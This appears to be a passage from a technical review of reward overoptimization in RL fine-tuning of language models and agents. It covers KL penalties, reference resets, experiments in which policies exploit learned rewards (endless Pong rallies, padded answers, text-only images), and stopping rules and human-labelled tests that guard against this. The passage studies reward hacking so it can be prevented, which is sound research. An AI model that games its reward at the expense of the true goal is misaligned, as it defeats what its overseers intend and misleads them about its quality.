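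GRPO commonly uses another estimate, $\pi_0/\pi - \ln(\pi_0/\pi) - 1$ for each sampled token. Its average over the current policy's tokens is the correct KL divergence. But the gradient that training follows, as given in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), weights each token by $\pi_0/\pi - 1$. Averaged over tokens from the current policy, this is the gradient of $D_{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, which has the arguments reversed. The reversed divergence penalises a policy only slightly for adding behaviour that $\pi_0$ almost never shows, as in the example with a probability of $10^{-100}$, and the drift bound no longer follows.

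### Moving the reference during training

A penalty strong enough to limit drift also limits improvement. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes this problem in a long training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, with rewards mainly from automatic checks of answers in mathematics, code, science and logic. As training progressed, the KL penalty could increasingly dominate the loss, and the policy updates shrank. The survey describes the same effect as a stall after a few hundred steps.

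NVIDIA responded by replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimizer's internal state, mainly when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving. The first run ended in instability and falling scores, but the same setup improved again after a reset. Later runs included further resets and added instruction-following data, more responses per prompt and, towards the end, a longer context. The final model scored 14.7% higher than the starting model on mathematics and 54.8% higher on logic puzzles. These results show that further training could keep improving the model, but they do not isolate the effect of the new reference, because each reset also restarted the optimizer and often coincided with other changes.

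Each reset returns the penalty to zero without moving the policy back. Suppose training reaches the exact optimum of the penalized objective before every reset. The first stage then gives $\pi_1(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat R(y)/\beta}$, the second multiplies by the same exponential again, and after $m$ stages

$$\pi_m(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{m\hat R(y)/\beta}.$$

A single stage with the coefficient $\beta/m$ would produce exactly this policy. Resetting the reference therefore gradually weakens the penalty. In the torque example, each stage moves the mean by 10, so the policy is never more than 50 nats from its current reference, but after four stages it is 800 nats from $\pi_0$.

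The drift bound was very loose in NVIDIA's run. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, so a reward between 0 and 1 would allow 10,000 nats of drift even before the first reset. The bound does not strictly apply, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and uses the estimate with the reversed gradient. NVIDIA relied on the rewards instead, arguing that automatic checks avoid the weaknesses of learned reward models. Even so, by the end of one run the model was repeating its answers and failing to stop, and the team added a penalty for responses that did not end properly.

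Some methods for training image generators update the reference continuously, using a running average of past parameters. This can make a drifting policy look stable. If the torque policy moves by 0.141 per update and the reference keeps 90% of its old value each time, the reference settles 1.27 behind the policy. The policy's divergence from the reference then stays at 0.81 nats, while its divergence from $\pi_0$ reaches 100 nats after 100 updates.

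Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, tested how quickly such a reference should move. They trained an image generator with a reward for legible text. A fast-moving reference sped up learning, but the divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable. The images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the text reward but lost the rest of the requested scene.

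Zhu and colleagues combine a slower reference with a second penalty that measures distance from the pretrained model and never resets. They scale this second penalty by each image's reward, so that low-scoring images can change freely while high-scoring ones stay closer to the pretrained model's output. Their method scored 0.92 on text accuracy, compared with 0.97 for DiffusionNFT, an earlier method with a moving reference. On ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences, their method matched the pretrained model's 0.87, while DiffusionNFT fell to −0.81. The two methods also differ in other ways, but these results fit Zhu and colleagues' explanation that unrestricted drift let the generator exploit the reward.

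### Training without a reference penalty

Other developers drop the reference penalty altogether. *Scaling Up RL* cites several papers on reasoning models for the argument that a model naturally diverges from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of reasoning, so a penalty would resist the change that training is supposed to produce. NVIDIA's team thinks this applies mostly to base models without supervised fine-tuning. Their own model could already write coherent reasoning, and they found that a small penalty kept training stable and responses diverse.

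Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their experiments because it widened the gap between the learned and gold rewards in their tests. Wang and colleagues omit the penalty from their regret-minimizing method because they prefer to correct the reward signal rather than limit how far the policy can optimize it.

Dropping the penalty also saves computation. The reference model is never trained, but it has to process every response the current policy generates. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that this can take a lot of compute at scale.

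According to the survey, methods with no regularization rely on clipping, dynamic sampling and reward normalization to keep training stable. Clipping compares the new policy with the one that generated the batch. Dynamic sampling removes prompts where the model's answers are all correct or all wrong, because a group-relative method learns nothing from them. Neither depends on the distance from $\pi_0$, so training can remain stable while the policy moves far beyond the responses on which anyone checked the reward.

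## What experiments with learned rewards have measured

To find out how such a drift affects the true return, an experimenter has to track the learned return, the true return, the size of each update and the distance from $\pi_0$ in the same run. The true return is the hardest to measure, since people usually learn a reward because they cannot write the true one down. Some experimenters therefore choose a task with a known score, such as a video game, and hide the score from the optimizer. Others treat a large reward model as the true reward and fit a smaller one to its judgements.

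### Simulated robots trained with TRPO

Christiano and colleagues used TRPO to optimize a learned reward on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as hopping, swimming and balancing a pendulum, which is close to the theorem's setting. The simulator computed a true reward that the algorithm never saw. In most runs, a synthetic judge compared pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour and always preferred the one with more true reward. With 700 comparisons, the policies nearly matched those that TRPO trained on the true reward. With 1,400, they did slightly better than those policies, perhaps because the learned reward was also high for behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

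Only a quarter of the comparisons used clips from the initial policy, a randomly initialized network. The rest used clips recorded during training. In a separate test, Christiano and colleagues collected all 700 comparisons at the start, and the resulting policies did poorly on the true reward. They explain that the policy's occupancy changes during training, so a reward model fitted at the start captures only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part can produce bizarre behaviour. In the Atari game Pong, where they used an algorithm without a trust region, one agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and its rallies went on endlessly.

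The two sets of robot runs used the same judge, number of comparisons and optimizer, so TRPO's limit on each update did not make up for the missing comparisons. However, a random policy is an unusually poor source of data. A robot that falls over at once provides no clips of good hopping, whereas a language model can already write reasonable responses before reinforcement learning begins. The published curves show only the true reward, so they do not show whether the learned return rose with every update. The theorem would not have guaranteed that rise either, because with the robots' discount factor of 0.995 and advantages of size 1, it can guarantee a gain only for updates below about 0.000003 nats.

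Another difficulty is that the theorem assumes a fixed reward, but the reward model changes as it is trained on new comparisons. After each change, an update that raised the old learned return may have lowered the new one. The only setting Christiano and colleagues had to adjust for TRPO was its entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour. They note that TRPO relies on its trust region to keep the policy exploring, which may not be enough when the reward changes.

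### Frozen reward models in Atari games

The robots may have failed only because the early clips were so uninformative. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested reward models trained on much better play. They trained agents on nine games, using an expert player's demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, mostly from a synthetic judge with access to the hidden score. The reward model kept learning from new comparisons throughout the 50 million steps of training. They then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

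The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the published curves for these three games, which show one run each, the learned return rises during training while the game score collapses.

A check on the original agents' play would not have revealed the problem. Ibarz and colleagues found that, on play by successful agents in both Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward matched the score well over stretches of 1,000 steps but less closely over 25. They suggest that the new agents exploited imprecisely timed rewards. For example, if a reward model gives credit just before the player picks up an object, an agent could collect it repeatedly by approaching the object and backing away. A successful agent would seldom do this, so the mistake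 would hardly affect the average error over its play.

The experiment had no trust region. The agents learned action values and nearly always took the action with the highest value, so a small change in the values could switch them to a different action. The experiment therefore shows that the learned and true returns can diverge under a frozen reward, but not how the size of the updates affects the gap. Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in score while the reward model kept receiving comparisons, especially when the labels were noisy.

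Other versions of the experiments used human judges, which introduced errors that a synthetic judge rules out. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges penalized dying, although the game score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. Extra comparisons from human judges still improved the score significantly in Pong.

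### A fitted curve for language models

Gao and colleagues measured the same separation in language models, with enough runs to fit a formula. Their gold reward was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. The initial policy generated pairs of responses, the gold model labelled the better one in each pair, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on up to 90,000 of these labels. Ackermann and colleagues (2025), who describe the same design, explain that the proxy is smaller because a small model imitating a large one is meant to resemble a large model imitating a person, whose judgements are more complex still.

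Gao and colleagues then optimized each proxy with PPO, without a reference penalty, or with best-of-$n$ sampling. The gold reward typically rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of $D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ and setting the initial policy's gold reward to zero, they fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

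where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Measured against its own peak, each curve has a fixed shape.

| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Best-of-$n$ gain, share of peak | Reinforcement learning gain, share of peak |
|---|---|---|
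| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 9 | −300% | −30% |

According to these formulas, a developer who goes moderately past the peak loses little. A policy trained by reinforcement learning becomes worse than the initial policy only when its KL divergence from that policy exceeds about 7.4 times the value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing the data, and they say it probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. It is also hard to predict the peak with this formula, because the peak's position depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. If that ratio is 3, the peak is at 55 nats, but if $\beta$ is a fifth smaller, the peak moves to 245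 nats.

In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of $\alpha$ fitted all the reward models, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as they grew. Larger reward models therefore allowed more optimization before the gold reward began to fall. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely did better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one started with a higher gold reward and gained less.

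Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons predicts how well it withstands optimization, whether a low loss came from a larger model or from more data. This supports using held-out tests to choose between reward models, but the curves still turn down for models that do well on such tests.

The downturn says something about the errors. Suppose the learned reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Responses with a higher learned reward would then have a higher gold reward on average, with the learned gain shrunk by the factor

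$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

If the noise had half the variance of the gold reward, two thirds of every gain in the learned reward would be real, and the gold reward would never fall. It did fall, so the errors cannot have been of this kind. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy moves to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, the reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, and the policy may then write answers far longer than any in that data.

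### The gold model's own mistakes

One of the prompts in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 sampling selects "A sponge", which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-1,000 selects a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, so the proxy's mistake is visible in the gold score. But best-of-30,000 selects a description of a pothole, which has a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

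Averages over many prompts hide such cases. Gao and colleagues name the difference between gold labels and human intentions as the main limitation of their work. They add that reward models may resemble one another in ways that they do not resemble people. If the gold and proxy models share a mistake, a policy that exploits it appears to improve. Newer gold models have the same limitation. The one used in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), built on Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with 75.2% of the preferences in its validation data, though some of the disagreement may reflect inconsistent labels rather than errors by the model.

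### The effect of a reference penalty

Gao and colleagues trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, using reference penalties with various coefficients. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably change the gold reward. With a stronger penalty, the policy settled closer to the initial policy, at the same gold reward that an unpenalized run had at that distance. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping.

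On this evidence, the penalty limits how far the policy drifts, as the bound in the last section implies, but it does not produce better responses at the same distance. It can still prevent a large loss, as it did for the language models that Laidlaw and colleagues trained. Stopping training early at the right point might have worked as well, and either method needs some way to find the right distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

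They also report, but cannot explain, that PPO's implicit penalty on the size of each update appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit reference penalty did. If small updates only delayed the drift, they would not improve the gold reward at a given distance from $\pi_0$, so the path the policy takes may matter as well as the distance. But Gao and colleagues mostly kept PPO's default settings and did not vary the update size separately, so their runs cannot settle this.

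### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model. Under a reference penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat R(y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ plus a constant for each prompt. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The policy then defines an implicit reward, and training does not require sampling responses or estimating advantages. The theorems on policy updates do not apply, but it is still unclear what happens far from $\pi_0$.

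Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths each, and had GPT-4 choose between the model's summary and the one in the dataset. Win rates generally rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, though IPO showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. With weak penalties, models of that size often had their highest win rates after a quarter of one pass through the data.

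Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-$n$ formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in the square root of KL divergence, but they don't favour the logarithmic reinforcement learning formula over the quadratic in $d$.

Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation for DPO and SLiC between how accurately the implicit reward predicted preferences and how good the policy's summaries were. They found a weak relation for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

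They trace part of the problem to responses that are absent from the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains two comparisons of the first two, with opposite preferences. If the reference policy gives those two responses equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest when the trained policy does too. The loss is therefore the same whether the policy gives each of them 50%, or gives each 1% and the unseen third response 98%. In a small artificial problem with one comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. A separate reward model can also score unseen responses incorrectly, but in direct methods the fitting step itself can raise their probability.

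### How far more comparisons help

The earlier experiments did not produce a clean formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the initial policy, the expected gain in true reward is at most

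$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ follows from the same argument as the earlier KL bound for thin-tailed errors, applied to the true reward instead of the error. The part with $M$ comes from counting the responses in the comparisons. There are at most $2M$, of which an average of $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of the relevant ones. The largest of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean. If $p = 1$, the limit is $3.8\sigma$ for 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ for 300,000, an increase of 37% for 500 times as much data.

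Aouad and colleagues prove that suitable comparisons and a suitable proxy achieve a gain of the same order. They conclude that developers should let the KL budget $K$ grow in proportion to $\ln(pM)$, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization. In their theory, however, a larger budget can never reduce the expected learned or true gain. The two are equal because the proxy gives each response its average true reward given the comparisons. The decline in experiments comes from reward models that fall short of this ideal. The formula is also not a strict limit for real reward models, because they generalize from one response to another, while the theory assumes that rewards are independent.

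To test the effect of $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 pairs per prompt. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 pairs by adding prompts. For each trained proxy, they applied best-of-$N$ selection to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold reward at any $N$. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the responses by the exponential of their learned reward, like the exponential update in the three-response example.

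The table compares straight-line fits against four functions of $M$. A value of 1 means a perfect fit.

| Proxy and method | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | $\ln M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels, best-of-$N$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels, best-of-$N$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels, best-of-$N$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
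| 4 billion, exact labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The logarithmic forms fit far better than the other two, so the returns to additional comparisons clearly diminish. The evidence for a square root of $\ln M$ rather than a straight line in $\ln M$ is weaker, because $\ln M$ only doubles over the tested range, from 6.4 to 12.6, and the two curves look similar over such a short range. With exact labels, the difference in fit was statistically significant for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. The abstract reports fits of 97% to 99%, but this excludes the runs with noisy labels, which had fits of 94.7% to 96.3%.

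The experiment tests only half of the formula, because each data point uses whichever $N$ or tilting strength gave the highest gold reward, a choice that a developer without a gold model could not make. The fits also do not estimate $p$, which is needed to convert a number of comparisons into a KL budget. Aouad and colleagues trained no policy, so their results describe selection among the initial policy's responses, not a sequence of updates that could drift away from that policy.

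### Update size and total drift in the same run

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports both KL divergences that matter for the theorem, the one between consecutive policies and the one from the reference policy. The paper compares PPO with a reference penalty to a version that instead rewards the policy for keeping its output varied, so no term keeps it close to the reference. With a well-tuned reference penalty, the divergence from the reference grew quickly at first and slowly afterwards. Without the penalty, the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted at a roughly constant rate and did not collapse immediately, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at similar divergences. The same divergence can therefore be tolerable for one model and harmful for another.

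The experimenters then tried to stabilize the 2.8-billion-parameter model by narrowing PPO's clipping range, which is commonly set to 0.2. Even at 0.0001, the drift kept growing and the model eventually overoptimized.

This result suggests that tiny updates can add up to a harmful distance, but it does not isolate the effect of accumulation. In the runs without a reference penalty, the divergence between consecutive policies also increased during training, which agrees with the earlier finding that clipping does not enforce a trust region. The runs with a reference penalty, under an otherwise unchanged training set-up, showed no such increase, which suggests that the penalty restrained the individual updates as well as the total. To isolate accumulation, an experimenter would have to hold the divergence between consecutive policies at a fixed small value and measure the gold reward as the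 total divergence grows.

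## Stopping early or checking the reward again during training

In many of these experiments, the gold reward peaked partway through training, but only someone who could see the gold reward would know when. A developer without it can either work out from the learned reward when further updates have become unsafe or collect new evidence about the true reward during training.

### Rewards as directions

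*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) takes the first approach, stopping early. A policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by its occupancy measure. Each policy can therefore be represented as a point whose coordinates are its occupancies of all state-action pairs, and each reward function as a direction in which the return rises at a constant rate. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies.

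Part of a reward function may be perpendicular to the space that the polytope occupies. Changing the policy cannot produce movement in that direction, so this part never affects which policy is better. This part is exactly the potential-based shaping described earlier. Karwowski and colleagues remove it from both rewards and measure the angle between the remaining parts. The angle is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

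Steepest ascent moves the point in the direction that raises the learned return fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the learned reward, so the true return also rises if the angle between the learned and true rewards is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the face. The new direction can be more than 90 degrees from the true reward, in which case the true return falls.

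For example, suppose a model can give an irrelevant answer, a concise answer or a padded answer to a question. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.8. The judges prefer longer answers, so the learned rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. The angle between the two rewards is 22 degrees. The polytope is a triangle, and training starts in the middle, with each answer equally likely.

| Point on the path | Irrelevant | Concise | Padded | Learned return | True return |
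|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Edge of the triangle | 0% | 44% | 56% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Early in training, the model mostly learns to avoid the irrelevant answer, which raises both rewards. Once it has stopped giving that answer, it chooses only between the other two, which the two rewards rank differently.

Karwowski and colleagues expect most policy optimization algorithms to follow roughly this kind of path. The exponential updates in the earlier example with the bluff never reduce any probability to zero, so their path curves inside the triangle rather than turning at a face. The true return still rises and then falls.

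### A stopping rule for a known angle

Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the learned and true rewards is at most $\theta$. Consider an update from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$ whose direction makes an angle $\varphi$ with the learned reward. The true reward could lie up to $\theta$ farther away, so the update is certain not to lower the true return only if $\varphi + \theta$ is at most 90 degrees. This condition is the same as $\cos\varphi \ge \sin\theta$, and the developer can compute the cosine from the learned return:

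$$\cos\varphi = \frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\hat R}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|\;\|M\hat R\|}.$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi_i$ as a list of coordinates, scaled so that its product with the rewards is the discounted return, and $M\hat R$ is the learned reward without its harmless part. The rule is to stop before the first update where the cosine is below $\sin\theta$. (The pseudocode in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round. The theorem also allows angles above 90 degrees, but no update is certain to help under so loose a bound.)

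In the example, $\sin\theta$ is 0.37. The cosine is 1 on the first stretch and 0.19 along the edge, so the rule stops at the edge, where the true return is highest.

Unlike the TRPO theorem, this result guarantees monotonic improvement in the true reward. It does not limit the size of an update. The cosine depends on the direction of the update, so an update that fails the test would still fail with a smaller step in the same direction.

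The cosine never increases along a path of steepest ascent. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, in this case, stopping at the first failure gives the best worst-case return of any policy on the path. If another algorithm's path lacks this property, the rule may stop too soon, but the true return still never falls. They also derive a penalized objective for finding the policy with the best worst-case return in the polytope. The penalty is proportional to $\tan\theta$ and to the size of the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the learned reward.

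### What stopping early costs

The rule has to be safe for every reward within the angle $\theta$, including many under which the return would have kept rising. If the learned reward in the example were exactly right, stopping at the edge would give a return of 0.91 instead of 1.

Karwowski and colleagues bound the final regret. With both rewards scaled to length 1, it is at most

$$\text{diameter of the polytope} - \|\eta_n - \eta_0\|\cos\theta.$$

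The first term is the most that any policy could gain over another, and the second is the progress already made. For the three answers, the bound on regret is 0.77 in the original units, while the actual regret is 0.11. The derivation also assumes that the whole path runs straight along the learned reward. This is correct for the first stretch, but progress can be smaller after a turn.

To find out how often the true return starts to fall, they generated grid worlds, trees, cliff walks and random decision processes with up to 512 states. For each one they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then solved each problem repeatedly, requiring less randomness from the policy each time, so that each solution optimized the proxy harder than the last. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400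 cases. Noisy advantage estimates cannot explain the drops, because they computed the solutions by value iteration from a known model.

The drops were larger for proxies at a wider angle and for discount factors closer to 1. The number of states made no significant difference. The 19.3% figure depends on how the experimenters sampled the rewards, so it is not an estimate for reward models fitted to human judgements.

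With the stopping rule, the true return did not drop in any of these cases. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. In the random decision processes, the average loss was 10%, but the median run lost almost nothing. The largest losses were in the cliff walks. The loss was usually smaller when the angle was small, and some runs ended with more true reward than full optimization would have given.

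The experimenters had a large advantage over developers in real training because they generated both rewards and could calculate the angle between them. If a developer's bound on the angle is too low, the protection can disappear completely. In the example, a bound of 10 degrees would give a threshold of 0.17, and the policy would move all the way to the padded answer.

### The angle and the validation data

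Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle between the learned and true rewards from the amount of training data or from expert judgements. Comparisons from the initial policy are poor evidence for this angle, because it weights every state-action pair equally, however rarely the initial policy visits that pair. In the earlier example with an adequate answer, a good answer and a bluff, the learned and true rewards had a correlation of 0.91 under the initial policy. That correlation is the cosine of a 24-degree angle. When the three answers are weighted equally, the angle is 131 degrees, and the stopping rule would not allow any updates.

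The same proof works with the weighted angle. If $r$ is the correlation under the initial policy, $\sigma_{\hat R}$ the standard deviation of the learned reward there, and $J$ the average reward, an update is certain not to lower the true return if

$$\frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\hat R}(\pi_i)}{\sigma_{\hat R}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}(d_{i+1}-d_i)^2/d_0}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

This rule is similar to the chi-squared penalty but applies to each update separately. For the exponential updates, the threshold is 0.405. The left side is almost exactly 1 for the first update, 0.408 for the 13th and 0.346 for the 14th, so the rule stops after 13 updates, when the true return is at its peak. The rule is this precise, like the earlier bounds, because there are only three responses.

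The rule also needs the right value of $r$. If the developer estimated $r$ from a validation sample with no bluffs, the threshold would be 0 and the rule would never stop training. The developer needs labelled samples from later policies to learn about behaviour that the initial policy almost never shows.

Karwowski and colleagues sketch an algorithm of this kind. Whenever the stopping rule fails, the algorithm uses an expensive source of true reward information to get a better proxy and a smaller angle, then continues. They prove that it reaches the best policy for the true reward if the angle can be made as small as necessary.

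### Testing each update with new labels

A more direct check runs the stopping test from conservative policy iteration with scores from people who know the true reward, instead of the learned reward. The test estimates the candidate's policy advantage and stops training if the estimate is too small. With these scores, it estimates the true policy advantage even if the reward model is wrong.

For a language model that gives one response per prompt, the developer draws a prompt, samples one response from the current policy and one from the candidate, and asks a judge to score both from 0 to 1. The difference between the scores lies between −1 and 1, and its average over many prompts is the true policy advantage. In a task with many steps, the developer samples a state as in the original test, and judges compare the returns of two continuations from that state. The continuations differ in which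 policy chooses the first action.

Kakade and Langford use Hoeffding's inequality to decide how many samples are enough. For $k$ independent pairs with differences between −1 and 1,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{\mathbb{A}} - \mathbb{A}| > \Delta\big) \le 2e^{-k\Delta^2/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

pairs give an error of at most $\Delta$ with probability $1-\delta$. The developer then accepts the candidate only if the measured advantage is above $\Delta$. An estimate slightly above zero would not be enough, because the true advantage could still be negative.

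If the test has to be right at every update of a run, the probabilities of failure add up, so each update gets an equal share of $\delta$. The table gives the number of labelled pairs needed for 99% confidence over the whole run.

| Updates | Accuracy $\Delta$ | Pairs per update | Pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 4,239 | 4,239 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 7,923 | 792,300 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 198,070 | 19.8 million |
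| 7,200 | 0.033 | 25,525 | 184 million |

The last row shows the longest run that conservative policy iteration allows at $\varepsilon_G = 0.1$. Testing 100 updates instead of one less than doubles the number of labels each test needs, because the number of updates appears only inside the logarithm. But every update needs its own labels, so the total for 100 updates is almost nine times the largest set of comparisons that Gao and colleagues used to train a reward model.

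If a candidate passes, a small enough step towards it raises the true return with the stated confidence. The learned reward is used only to find candidates. Its errors can waste labels on bad candidates, but they can lower the true return only if the test wrongly passes a candidate. The candidate that always bluffs has a true policy advantage of −0.419, and 67 pairs would be enough to reject it with 99% confidence. A better policy may still exist after a rejection, and someone with a better reward model might find a candidate that passes.

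Testing a small update takes many pairs. In conservative policy iteration, the developer can test the distant candidate and then take a small step towards it. TRPO produces only a new policy very close to the old one, so the developer has to test the small change itself. In the bluff example, the first exponential update raises the true return by 0.0037, and confirming a gain that small takes nearly 800,000 pairs.

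Testing a block of updates together can save labels. Between the 10th and 20th exponential updates, the true return falls by 0.086, and a test with 4,239 pairs would very probably reject the block. The test could still miss a drop if the true return falls and recovers within the block.

Another way is to use the measured spread of the differences instead of the worst possible spread, which Hoeffding's inequality allows for. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the usual normal approximation gives an accuracy of 0.05 with only about 110 pairs. That estimate is unreliable when the candidate is occasionally disastrous, since a small sample may contain none of the disasters.

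Each test also needs new labels. If the developer uses the labels from one test to improve the reward model, the next candidate may be fitted to chance patterns in those labels, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to a test that reuses them.

In practice, people often say which of two responses is better without scoring either one. A test based on these comparisons guards against a drop in the win rate, but the win rate can rise while the average true reward falls. For example, a candidate policy that is slightly better on 60% of prompts and much worse on the rest would pass the test.

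### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues try to keep the reward model accurate without any new labels. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, gives more weight to the comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. A comparison of $y_1$ and $y_2$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}.$$

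With these weights, the average loss over the old data equals the expected loss on the current policy's responses. The method trains the policy on 100,000 samples, refits the reward model with new weights, and repeats. At each refit, it also resets the value network and makes the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty, since the reward model should be most accurate on that policy's responses.

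The guarantee is that the reward model's loss on the current policy's responses approaches the lowest loss that any model of its type could have. The error is proportional to $W/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $W$ is the largest weight, assuming that the model's complexity falls at the usual rate. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the policy still might not converge to the best one.

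The largest weight can be very large. If the current policy makes every token 3% more probable in two 300-token responses, their comparison gets a weight of about 50 million. Weights of this size would make the fit depend on a few comparisons, so in the main language model experiments the method raises them to the power 0.001, which turns 50 million into 1.02. The resulting reward model is therefore close to an unweighted one, and the theorem does not apply to it.

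The policies nevertheless improved. The table gives win rates against the reference responses, as judged by a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters.

| Task and policy size | Standard training | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1 billion | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, 1 billion | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
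| Chat, 1.5 billion | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Separate runs on summaries suggest that much of the improvement came from the new KL reference. Standard training had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between 67.5% and 68.6% may be noise. A comparison with a reward model refitted with equal weights would show how much the weights contribute.

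Even ideal weights cannot add information about responses missing from the data. If none of the labelled responses is a bluff, no weighting will correct the score for bluffing.

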